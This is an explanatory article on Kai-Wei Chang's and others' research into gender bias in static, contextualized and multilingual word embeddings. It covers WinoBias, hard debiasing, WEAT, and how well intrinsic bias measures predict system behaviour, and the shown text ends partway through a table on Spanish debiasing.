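# Kai-Wei Chang's work on gender bias in contextualized and multilingual language representations

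## What was known about gender bias in word embeddings by early 2019

Programs for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, usually represent each word with a word embedding. This is a list of numbers, or vector, learned from large amounts of text by tracking which words occur near which others. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, and so do words linked by stereotype in the text. In embeddings learned from English news and web pages, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman". Researchers call this gender bias, and since 2016 they have tried to measure it, remove it, and work out how it affects the programs that use the vectors.

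Kai-Wei Chang, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked on the problem from the beginning. His group's UCLA page gives its long-term goal as "fair, accountable, and robust language processing technology", and on his homepage Chang now describes a wider programme that covers models of both images and text. In his 2023 slides *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, he sorted the harms into three kinds: representational harms, where a system portrays a group unfairly; allocational harms, where it distributes resources unfairly; and what he called vulnerability impacts, where it leaves some people more open to manipulation and harm than others. His remedies were to admit a system's limitations, understand the harms, build data and tools that reveal how models behave, and control the models. One of his examples was a project on reports of violent deaths,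 in which about 5% of the victims were LGBT and language models did badly on such underrepresented groups.

Three papers from 2019 and 2020 extended the study of gender bias beyond fixed English word vectors. Chang is the last of six authors on *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) and the last of seven on *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019). In computer science, the last author is usually the senior researcher. Chang is fourth of five on *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020). Jieyu Zhao, its first author, did most of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and the other three co-authors worked at Microsoft.

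### Vectors, cosines and alignment

A static embedding gives each word one vector, the same in every sentence. GloVe, word2vec and fastText are the common kinds, often with 300 numbers per word. To compare two words, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An invented embedding of four words, with two numbers per word, is enough to show how bias looks. All four vectors have length 1.

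| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| she | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.28 |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 1 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 0.6 |
| engineer | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 | 0.936 |

Nothing in the definition of "nurse" makes it female, yet it sits much closer to "she".

ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, produce contextualized embeddings. Instead of storing one vector per word, they run a neural network over the whole sentence and compute a new vector for each occurrence, so "nurse" has different vectors in "the nurse finished his shift" and "the nurse finished her shift". This leaves no fixed list of vectors to inspect and correct, so the 2019 paper on ELMo used other methods to look for gender.

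Static embeddings trained separately on two languages are not directly comparable because the axes of each embedding are arbitrary. Suppose a Spanish embedding put "ella" (she) at (−0.8, 0.6) and "él" (he) at (−0.8, −0.6). The cosine between "she" and "ella" would then be 0, although the words are translations of each other. Rotating the Spanish plane clockwise by a quarter turn would put "ella" exactly on "she" and "él" on "he". This process is called alignment, and English is the target space here because it stays fixed. Real languages never match this neatly, so alignment programs only bring translations close together. Early methods learned any linear map from one space to the other. Later ones, as Zhao and colleagues recount, allowed only orthogonal maps, which turn or reflect the space without stretching it. This choice matters for the study of bias because an orthogonal map preserves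 every cosine between Spanish words, whereas stretching can change them. Once two languages share a space, a model trained on labelled English text can run on Spanish words, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

### Finding gender in the vectors and taking it out

In the invented example, subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), so gender runs along the horizontal axis. Differences between real word pairs are less clear because the words have other meanings. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, from a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. They computed the ten differences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the lines along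 which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction, $g$.

A word's projection on $g$ then measures how far it leans female or male. The most female-leaning occupations on the simpler she–he line included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most male-leaning included maestro, skipper and philosopher. This ordering agreed moderately with American crowd workers' judgments of how stereotyped the same occupations were (a rank correlation of 0.51). Bolukbasi and colleagues also averaged $|\cos(w,g)|$ over 327 occupation words and got 0.08, which they took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The average alone is weak support for that, because a randomly chosen direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046. Which words lean, and in which direction, is stronger evidence.

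Their remedy, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralizing, takes every word that ought to be gender-neutral, subtracts its component along $g$ and rescales what remains to length 1:

$$\vec{w}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

In the example, "nurse" moves from (0.28, 0.96) to (0, 1), and its cosine with both "she" and "he" becomes 0.8. The second step, equalizing, makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along $g$, where they are equally far from zero on opposite sides. "Babysit" is then exactly as close to one as to the other. But equalizing also removes legitimate differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather". Someone also has to decide which words should be neutral. Most English nouns qualify, but every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, so the method cannot be applied to Spanish unchanged.

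The other measure that the later papers inherit came from outside Chang's circle. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words with categories. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, occupations), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, male and female terms). The association of one word $w$ is

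$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the test statistic is the difference between the two target sets:

$$T=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

For "engineer" versus "nurse" and "he" versus "she", the invented vectors give a test statistic of 0.336 − (−0.336) = 0.672. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the test splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the resulting statistic is larger than the original. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' mean associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all target words.

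In GloVe vectors trained on web text, male names were associated more with career words and female names more with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Each set contained eight words. The maximum effect size for two sets of equal size is 2, so the sets were almost completely separate. Caliskan and colleagues warned against reading the effect size like a result from psychology, since the "subjects" are words, not people.

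They also found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in American labor statistics. An embedding that places "nurse" near "she" therefore reflects who actually works as a nurse. Hard debiasing treats the same closeness as a defect, on the view that the word's meaning does not include gender and that a program ranking job candidates should not act as if it did. Measuring the vectors cannot settle whether the closeness is a bias, because the two views disagree about what the vectors are for.

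### WinoBias

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), with Chang again as last author, examined what programs do with such associations. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun or noun phrase refers to. The paper's test set, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences, each with two people named by occupation and one pronoun. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, using 40 occupations from US Department of Labor statistics, ranging from carpenter (2% women) to secretary (95%).

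A typical item is "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake." The pronoun refers to the secretary, and most secretaries are women, so the sentence is pro-stereotypical. Changing "she" to "he" makes the sentence anti-stereotypical, but the pronoun still refers to the secretary. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant to the answer in both versions. A system passes if it does equally well on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets.

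The developer sentence is Type 1 because its grammar allows either reading, and only knowledge of the world (people get corrected for their own mistakes) shows which is right. In Type 2 sentences, the syntax also helps identify who the pronoun refers to. An example would be "The manager met the hairdresser and then thanked her for the advice", where "her" cannot be the manager because English would then require "herself". A system therefore has less need to rely on stereotypes in Type 2 sentences.

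Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems, one rule-based, one built on hand-designed features, and one neural system that used GloVe vectors. All three did better on the pro-stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 points in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds. At about the same time, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, confirmed bias in three systems using sentence pairs that differed only in the pronoun's gender.

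OntoNotes, the standard training text for the task, was part of the cause. More than 80% of the entities it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title. So the WinoBias team made a second copy of the text with the genders swapped. They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", to avoid sentences like "John went to her house", and then applied swapping rules derived from crowd workers' edits ("she" to "he", "mother" to "father"). They trained the system on both copies so that gender no longer predicted who did what. They also replaced the GloVe vectors with hard-debiased ones.

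The table below shows the neural system's Type 1 scores on the development half of WinoBias, with its ordinary OntoNotes score in the last column.

| Training | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | OntoNotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 67.7 |
| Coded names, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 66.5 |
| Coded names, swapped text | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
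| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 |

The gap between the two WinoBias sets nearly closes, and the ordinary score barely changes. The average over the two sets also rises only slightly, from 62.7 to 63.4. The system lost a shortcut that had helped it on half the sentences and hurt it on the other half, but it became hardly better at working out who a pronoun refers to.

WinoBias is also deliberately hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development text instead, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, which suggests that it relies on stereotypes mostly when it lacks other clues. They noted that WinoBias can show that a system has gender bias, but a system that passes may still be biased.

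### What debiasing leaves behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (March 2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that hard debiasing hides bias more than it removes it. They made the same argument about a 2018 variant of GloVe, also co-authored by Chang, that concentrates gender in a single coordinate, which the user can then discard. Neutralizing deletes one direction out of 300. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because those words are still similar along the other 299 directions.

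One test of a debiased embedding used the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original embedding, excluding those on a list of inherently gendered words. A clustering program, given no gender labels, split the debiased vectors into two groups that matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing.

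These figures show that gender is recoverable. It is harder to say how much of it is stereotype, because the most female-leaning words included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any embedding that represents meaning well should group together. The result for professions avoids most of this problem. Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours, and this count correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after. Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen the phenomenon in 2016, when they observed that "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football" and attributed most of that to gender, but their hard debiasing worked only on the gender direction.

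Whether the leftover clusters matter depends on what a program does with them. Intrinsic measures, such as the projection on $g$, WEAT and the clustering test, look only at the representations. Extrinsic measures, such as the WinoBias gap, compare how well a system performs a task for different groups. A hiring program that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men is extrinsically biased, even if intrinsic measures find no bias in its vectors.

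Research on debiasing embeddings assumed that reducing bias on intrinsic measures would also reduce it in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier work that had confirmed this. Citing Gonen and Goldberg, they expected methods built on the gender direction to shift WEAT scores without changing how systems behave. The WinoBias results don't fit that expectation well. When names had already been replaced with codes, switching to hard-debiased vectors cut the neural system's Type 1 gap from more than 21 points to 7.9, even though hard debiasing leaves the clusters of gender-biased words largely in place. This result comes from one system on one task, with static vectors.

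## Gender bias in ELMo, and whether it predicts what systems do

In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, presented in June 2019, Zhao and colleagues looked for gender in ELMo's training text and vectors. They then used WinoBias to test a coreference system that relied on those vectors, and tried to close the gap between its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores.

### The training text

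ELMo was trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of English news text. Zhao and colleagues counted the male pronouns (he, his, him) and female pronouns (she, her) in it, and how often each kind occurred with the WinoBias occupations. The rates in brackets come from dividing the paper's counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Pronouns | Total | With male-stereotyped occupations | With female-stereotyped occupations |
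| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 5,300,000 | 170,000 (32.1 per 1,000) | 81,000 (15.3 per 1,000) |
| Female | 1,600,000 | 33,000 (20.6 per 1,000) | 36,000 (22.5 per 1,000) |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that male pronouns occur with occupation words more often than female pronouns do, whether the occupation is stereotyped as male or female. That is true of the raw counts, but mostly because the text has 3.3 times as many male pronouns. Male and female pronouns occur with the listed occupations at similar rates, 47 and 43 per 1,000 pronouns respectively. But male pronouns occur with male-stereotyped occupations about twice as often as with female-stereotyped ones, while female pronouns occur with both about equally.

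The raw counts still matter, since a model learns from every occurrence. Even female-stereotyped occupations appear with a male pronoun in 69% of these cases. But the counts don't show who the pronoun refers to, so "the nurse called him" would add to the male total.

### Gender in the vectors

ELMo's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so "nurse" has no single vector to project on a gender direction. Zhao and colleagues instead took 400 sentences from OntoNotes that had at least one gendered word and made a copy of each with the genders swapped. They subtracted each occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other, then ran principal component analysis on the differences.

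Two components stood out. To interpret them, Zhao and colleagues plotted occupation words from a few WinoBias sentence pairs. The first component separated words in sentences with "he" from words in sentences with "she". The second separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse", regardless of the pronoun. They called these contextual gender and occupational gender, and contrasted them with the single component in GloVe.

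That contrast is less solid than it looks, because the two analyses subtract different things. The static gender direction comes from differences between gendered words, such as "she" minus "he". The ELMo components come from differences between two occurrences of the same occupation word, which would all be zero in GloVe. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, stayed closer to the older procedure. They swapped gendered words in sampled sentences, subtracted the ELMo vectors of the gendered words themselves, and found one dominant direction. The second component may therefore well come from the choice of words, and be little evidence of a difference between ELMo and GloVe.

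Zhao and colleagues next tested whether a classifier could predict a person's gender from ELMo's vector for their occupation. They collected OntoNotes sentences like "the engineer went back to her home", 539 for training and 62 for testing, and added a gender-swapped copy of each. Every occupation therefore appeared equally often with each gender, so a classifier could beat 50% only by using gender information that ELMo had carried into the occupation's vector from the rest of the sentence. Their classifier was right for 95.1% of male contexts and 80.6% of female ones.

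The paper gives no margin of error, so the calculations here are not from it. The percentages fit 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62, a difference of nine sentences. Treating the two sets as independent gives a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 3 to 26 points. A paired test suits the data better, since both sets contain the same sentences with the genders swapped. Its p-value depends on how many sentences the classifier got wrong in both versions, but it must be between 0.004 and 0.035. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

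Its meaning is less clear. Zhao and colleagues took it to show that ELMo represents male information more accurately than female information. But a contextualized embedding should carry gender information from "her" over to "engineer", and a coreference system needs that information, so only the asymmetry could count as bias. A two-way classifier can also gain accuracy on one answer by losing accuracy on the other, and this one answered "male" in about 71 of 124 cases. Since the training data were balanced, something in the vectors must have pushed it toward "male", but the vectors don't necessarily hold less information about women.

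### ELMo on WinoBias

For the behavioural test, Zhao and colleagues used a 2018 coreference system that uses both GloVe and ELMo vectors. They compared it with the 2017 GloVe system from the WinoBias study. The table shows F1 scores on the development half of WinoBias. Type 1 sentences require world knowledge, while Type 2 sentences also have grammatical clues.

| System | Type 1 pro | Type 1 anti | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | OntoNotes |
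| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 | 72.7 |
| Same, gender-swapped training text added | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 |
| Same, GloVe neutralized | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 71.0 |
| Same, GloVe and ELMo neutralized | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 71.1 |

In the introduction, which is the same in the published version, Zhao and colleagues described the ELMo system's gap in the hardest setting as "nearly 30% higher" than that of a similar GloVe system. But in their table, the ELMo system's Type 1 gap is 29.6 points, which is 3.0 points, or about 11%, wider than the GloVe system's. They probably reported the whole gap as if it were the difference between the two systems. They tested whether each gap differs from zero, and both do, but they didn't test whether the two gaps differ from each other.

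On Type 2 sentences, the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores is about half as wide for the 2018 system as for the 2017 one. The anti-stereotypical score rose from 75.2 to 85.9, so the newer system made much better use of grammar when grammar could settle the question. On Type 1 sentences, the anti-stereotypical score hardly changed, and the improvement was all in the pro-stereotypical score. These changes are hard to attribute to ELMo because the two systems also differ in design.

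Adding gender-swapped text to the training data nearly closed both gaps, though other changes may have contributed. The GloVe system with this remedy has exactly the WinoBias scores that Zhao and colleagues reported in 2018 for a system that combined swapped text, names replaced with codes, and hard-debiased vectors. The ELMo system probably used debiased GloVe vectors too. The main practical drawbacks are the need to retrain and a 1.7-point drop on OntoNotes.

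Neutralization avoids retraining. At test time, the program makes a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, runs ELMo on both versions, and passes the average of the two vectors to the coreference system. Only the last row of the table applies this averaging to ELMo, and the gap there is 11.1. The 14.3 gap is for the variant that neutralized only GloVe, apparently by substituting hard-debiased vectors. (The printed scores in that row differ by 14.8; a pro-stereotypical score of 72.1 would fit both the printed gap and average.) Both variants lowered the OntoNotes score about as much as retraining did, by 1.7 and 1.6 points.

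Correcting the older, static GloVe vectors removed about half of the Type 1 gap, and averaging ELMo's vectors removed only another 3.2 points. This complicates the paper's claim that the system inherits its bias from ELMo, because a good part of the bias seems to come through GloVe. The result is also direct evidence that vectors affect behaviour, since the gap shrank when Zhao and colleagues changed the vectors and left the trained system as it was. They concluded that neutralization works only in simpler cases, where the sentence offers other clues. They wrote in the published abstract that the bias on WinoBias can be "eliminated", but their abstract on Chang's website has "reduced", which fits the remedies as a group better.

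### Are ELMo's vectors less biased than static ones?

In their abstract, Basta and colleagues described contextualized embeddings as less biased than static ones, even debiased static ones. They ran ELMo on English news text and applied the measures of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Gonen and Goldberg, but the results were mixed.

| Measure | Static | Static, hard-debiased | ELMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
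| Mean absolute cosine of professions with the gender direction | 0.08 | – | 0.03 |
| Clustering accuracy on gender-leaning words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| Classifier accuracy on gender-leaning words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% |

ELMo looked worse on a further test. Basta and colleagues correlated each profession's original bias with the share of stereotyped professions among its nearest neighbours, and found an average correlation of 0.89 over ten runs. In a similar test, Gonen and Goldberg had found a correlation of 0.606 for hard-debiased static vectors, and one below 0.89 for untreated vectors. Basta and colleagues were therefore more cautious in their conclusion than in their abstract. They could not say clearly whether contextualized embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, though they saw a tendency towards less bias.

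Some of that tendency is an artefact. The chance level is about 0.046 for vectors of 300 numbers but only about 0.025 for vectors of 1,024, the standard length of ELMo's. Against those baselines, the fall from 0.08 to 0.03 is much less impressive. The clustering comparison has a similar problem, because Gonen and Goldberg's labels came from a static embedding, and a clustering program is bound to recover them more easily from that embedding than from one trained on different text.

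The two papers can also both be right about ELMo, since they measured different things. For the cosine measure, Basta and colleagues excluded sentences that contained both a profession and a gendered word, so they measured the gender ELMo associates with "nurse" when nothing in the sentence indicates one. Zhao and colleagues' classifier measured how well the occupation's vector captures gender when a pronoun does indicate it. A model could have weak default associations and still encode the gender of "he" in that vector more reliably than the gender of "she". Neither measure shows what a coreference system will do.

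### Testing the step from vectors to behaviour

Establishing a general relationship between intrinsic and extrinsic measures takes many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so one ELMo model and one coreference system aren't enough. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made such a set by increasing or decreasing the bias in static embeddings. One method removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text to reduce bias, or some anti-stereotypical ones to increase it. The other adjusted vectors that had already been trained, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce bias, or the reverse to increase it. After each change, they measured WEAT again and trained a new system on the altered vectors.

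Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no correlation that held in every setting. They published scatterplots instead of a table of coefficients. For English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the WinoBias gap in word2vec embeddings and none in fastText embeddings. For English hate speech detection, they found no overall relationship. On one measure, a positive trend among embeddings altered after training cancelled out a negative trend among those altered before training. For Spanish hate speech detection, gender bias showed no positive correlation. They advised researchers to test applications directly.

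Part of this failure came from the word lists. These WEAT tests compare male and female terms with words for career and family, or for mathematics and art, whereas WinoBias uses occupations such as carpenter and secretary. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments on 45 embeddings, with WEAT words taken from WinoBias. The rank correlation with the WinoBias gap was then between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists.

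This is a large reversal, but the new lists also changed the embeddings. When Katô and Miyao measured bias with WinoBias occupations, they also used an expanded list of those occupations to raise and lower the bias, so they varied exactly the associations that WinoBias tests. A gap of about 10 points in F1 remained even when the WEAT score was zero, so they warned against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias. For hate speech against men and women, matching the words hardly helped (−0.14 to 0.33). They suggested that this is because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, while WinoBias tests almost directly which occupation goes with which pronoun.

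Chang returned to the question for contextualized models as third author of *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022). Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each measure, they computed how much a model's scores varied between groups such as men and women, then correlated these variances across models. One intrinsic measure, CEAT, adapts WEAT to contextualized vectors and uses pleasant and unpleasant words. Another, ILPS, measures how much more likely a model is to fill a blank with a given word when the sentence mentions a group. The table shows their correlations for gender.

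| Behaviour | CEAT | ILPS | CEAT with toxicity words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The last column shows the correlations after Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, to match the toxicity tasks. All three toxicity correlations rose or turned positive, one of them to 0.91. The correlation with sentiment, which the words no longer matched, became negative. This agrees with Katô and Miyao's finding, although most of the coefficients remained too small to be significant. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. For the text-generation rows the threshold is about 0.58, because seven models were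 unsuitable for that task and only 12 remained. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared ready-made models that differ in size, design and training text, rather than reducing the bias of one model and observing the effect.

Even two intrinsic measures of the same model can disagree. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) put gendered words and professions into supposedly neutral sentence frames and measured the associations in BERT. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, but the bias scores they produced did not correlate strongly. Results were more consistent when the researchers used the word's own vector instead of a vector for the whole sentence. They also compared five models on WinoBias and on the task of predicting people's professions from their biographies. One WEAT variant correlated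 strongly with bias in the biographies task, but they found no general link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias and advised against measures based on embeddings.

The choice of test sentences also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on WinoBias instead, there was no correlation (r² = 0.025). The problem has persisted as research has moved on from embeddings, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the same negative answer in its title.

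These studies support the view that an intrinsic score can track behaviour only when it uses nearly the same words and sentences as the task. At that point, testing the task itself takes about as much work. Zhao and colleagues' component plot and classifier were much less similar to WinoBias, so their evidence about behaviour has to come from the WinoBias table.

### WinoBias and large language models

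Researchers can put WinoBias questions to a chatbot directly, with no separate coreference system. Kapoor and Narayanan did this in 2023, and *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) reports the results. GPT-3.5 got 34% of anti-stereotypical questions wrong and 12% of stereotypical ones, while GPT-4 got 26% and 8% wrong. GPT-4 was slightly more biased than GPT-3.5 by the ratio of the two error rates (3.2 against 2.8), but less biased by the difference between them (18 points against 22).

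Kapoor and Narayanan thought it very likely that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on all of WinoBias, since the sentences are public on GitHub. If a model has memorized the answers, it will look fairer than it is. Memorization can't easily explain the gaps in these two models, because it should have narrowed them. It is a greater concern for any later model that passes, since that model may have memorized the answers.

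Kotek and colleagues therefore wrote 15 new sentence patterns, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and varied the pronoun and the order of the occupations. They asked four language models who was late. On average the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the female-stereotyped occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the male-stereotyped one when it was male. When names made the answer clear ("Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse"), the models were right 97% to 99% of the time, including when the answer went against stereotype.

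Unlike WinoBias items, these sentences have no correct answer, so choosing the nurse for "she" is not a mistake in the same sense and could be defended as a sensible guess based on who works in which job. In reply to that defense, Kotek and colleagues pointed out that the models' choices followed people's beliefs about occupations more closely than US employment figures, and were more lopsided than either. They also noted that the models' responses mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time, although the models could recognize it when asked.

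*The Confidence Trap* (2026) instead measures calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. It replaces occupational titles in WinoBias with "person" and has open models predict pronouns. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, had the worst calibration and leaned clearly towards male pronouns. GPT-J-6B and Falcon3-7B did best. On Winogender, the set of sentence pairs by Rudinger and colleagues, GPT-J-6B again had the lowest overall error but was much less well calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones. These figures are not comparable with the gaps Zhao and colleagues measured, and all three models are small and much weaker than the best models of 2026.

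Apple, where two of the researchers on Kotek's paper worked, has moved away from short pronoun puzzles altogether. In March 2026 it introduced ProText, a dataset of long English texts about people with stereotyped and neutral occupations, names and titles. Some of the texts contain no pronouns, so if a model adds a "he" when rewriting one, the gender came from the model.

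## Separating grammatical gender from bias in Spanish and French

Hard debiasing treats any lean of "nurse" towards "she" as a defect. In Spanish, however, "enfermera" means a female nurse and "enfermero" a male one, so "enfermera" should lean female, and the lean alone is not evidence of a stereotype. Nouns for things cause a different problem. "Luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, although neither has a sex. Articles and adjectives must agree with them, so "luna" occurs among the same feminine word forms as "mujer" (woman), and its vector ends up closer to female words.

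This drift can be larger than the stereotypes researchers are looking for. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on film and TV subtitles and tested them with WEAT. They reliably found the association of men with career and women with family in English and Dutch, which do not divide nouns into masculine and feminine, but not in German or Spanish. In German and Spanish, masculine nouns were associated with male words and feminine nouns with female words, with an effect size of 1.9 out of a possible 2. Each language had fewer than 3 million words of text, so the missing career stereotype is weak evidence that the stereotype is absent. Reducing every word to its dictionary form removed most of the grammatical effect, but it also erases the difference between "enfermera" and "enfermero",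 which is where a bias against women in an occupation might show.

### Two gender directions

Zhou and colleagues kept both forms and tried to separate two kinds of gender in fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. For semantic gender, they computed a gender direction, $d_{PCA}$, from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (man), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English. They needed another method for grammatical gender because nouns such as "luna" have no masculine partner to subtract. They collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups relative to the spread within each. This direction, $d_g$, predicted the gender of held-out nouns with 0.92 accuracy in Spanish and 0.83 in French.

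The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.389, since "mujer" is feminine in both senses. To get a purely semantic direction, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical part:

$$d_s=d_{PCA}-\langle d_{PCA},d_g\rangle\,d_g$$

For vectors of length 1, this turns the original direction by only about 23 degrees. The subtraction may also remove some semantic gender, because any nouns for people among the 6,000 used to find $d_g$ would bring semantic gender into it. The paper's examples of these nouns include "woman" as well as "water" and "table".

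In a plot of selected Spanish words, "map" and "spoon" lay near zero on the semantic gender direction, as they should. The masculine and feminine forms of each occupation lay on opposite sides of zero, but the feminine forms were further out. The two forms were symmetrical on the grammatical gender direction. Zhou and colleagues treated the asymmetry on the semantic direction as the bias.

### Scoring and correcting one pair

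Their score for an occupation with a masculine form $w_m$ and a feminine form $w_f$ is

$$b_w=\bigl|\,|s(w_m)|-|s(w_f)|\,\bigr|$$

where $s$ is the WEAT association, positive for words that lean male. Suppose $s$ is 0.10 for "enfermero" and −0.30 for "enfermera". The score is |0.10 − 0.30| = 0.20. If "enfermero" had 0.30 instead, the score would be 0, because each form would lean its own way equally.

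The correction works on the projections onto $d_s$, written here as $p_m$ and $p_f$, and on an anchor point $p_a$. It shifts the two forms until this quantity is zero:

$$|\,p_m+p_f-2p_a\,|$$

If "enfermero" (male nurse) projects to −0.10 on the semantic gender direction and "enfermera" (female nurse) to 0.30, with female as positive and the anchor at 0, the bias is the difference between their distances from the anchor, 0.20. Moving both forms 0.10 towards the male side puts them at −0.20 and 0.20, equally far from the anchor. They are still 0.40 apart, so the pair keeps its difference in meaning. For inanimate nouns like "spoon", the method removes the semantic gender component.

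Zhou and colleagues also tried using the aligned English word as the anchor. If "nurse" is at 0.15, the same pair moves the other way, to −0.05 and 0.35, and the Spanish words take on the English stereotype. Their hybrid method therefore hard-debiases English first, aligns Spanish to it, and then shifts the pairs.

### What the correction achieved

After Spanish embeddings are aligned with English ones, "abogado" (male lawyer) is closer to "lawyer" than "abogada" (female lawyer) is, while "enfermera" (female nurse) is closer to "nurse" than "enfermero" (male nurse) is. Part of this pattern comes from the English embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues hard-debiased those before alignment, the masculine forms were closer to the English words in their plot of five occupations.

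For a summary figure, they modified WEAT to add up $s$ separately over all masculine and all feminine forms, then compare the absolute values of the two sums. They also tested translation by analogy. In "good" is to "doctor" as "buena" (feminine "good") is to ___, for example, the correct answer is "doctora". A correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and the table gives averages over 406 Spanish adjective–occupation pairs.

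| Method | Modified WEAT | p | Feminine answers | Masculine answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.69 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 0.694 | 0.487 |
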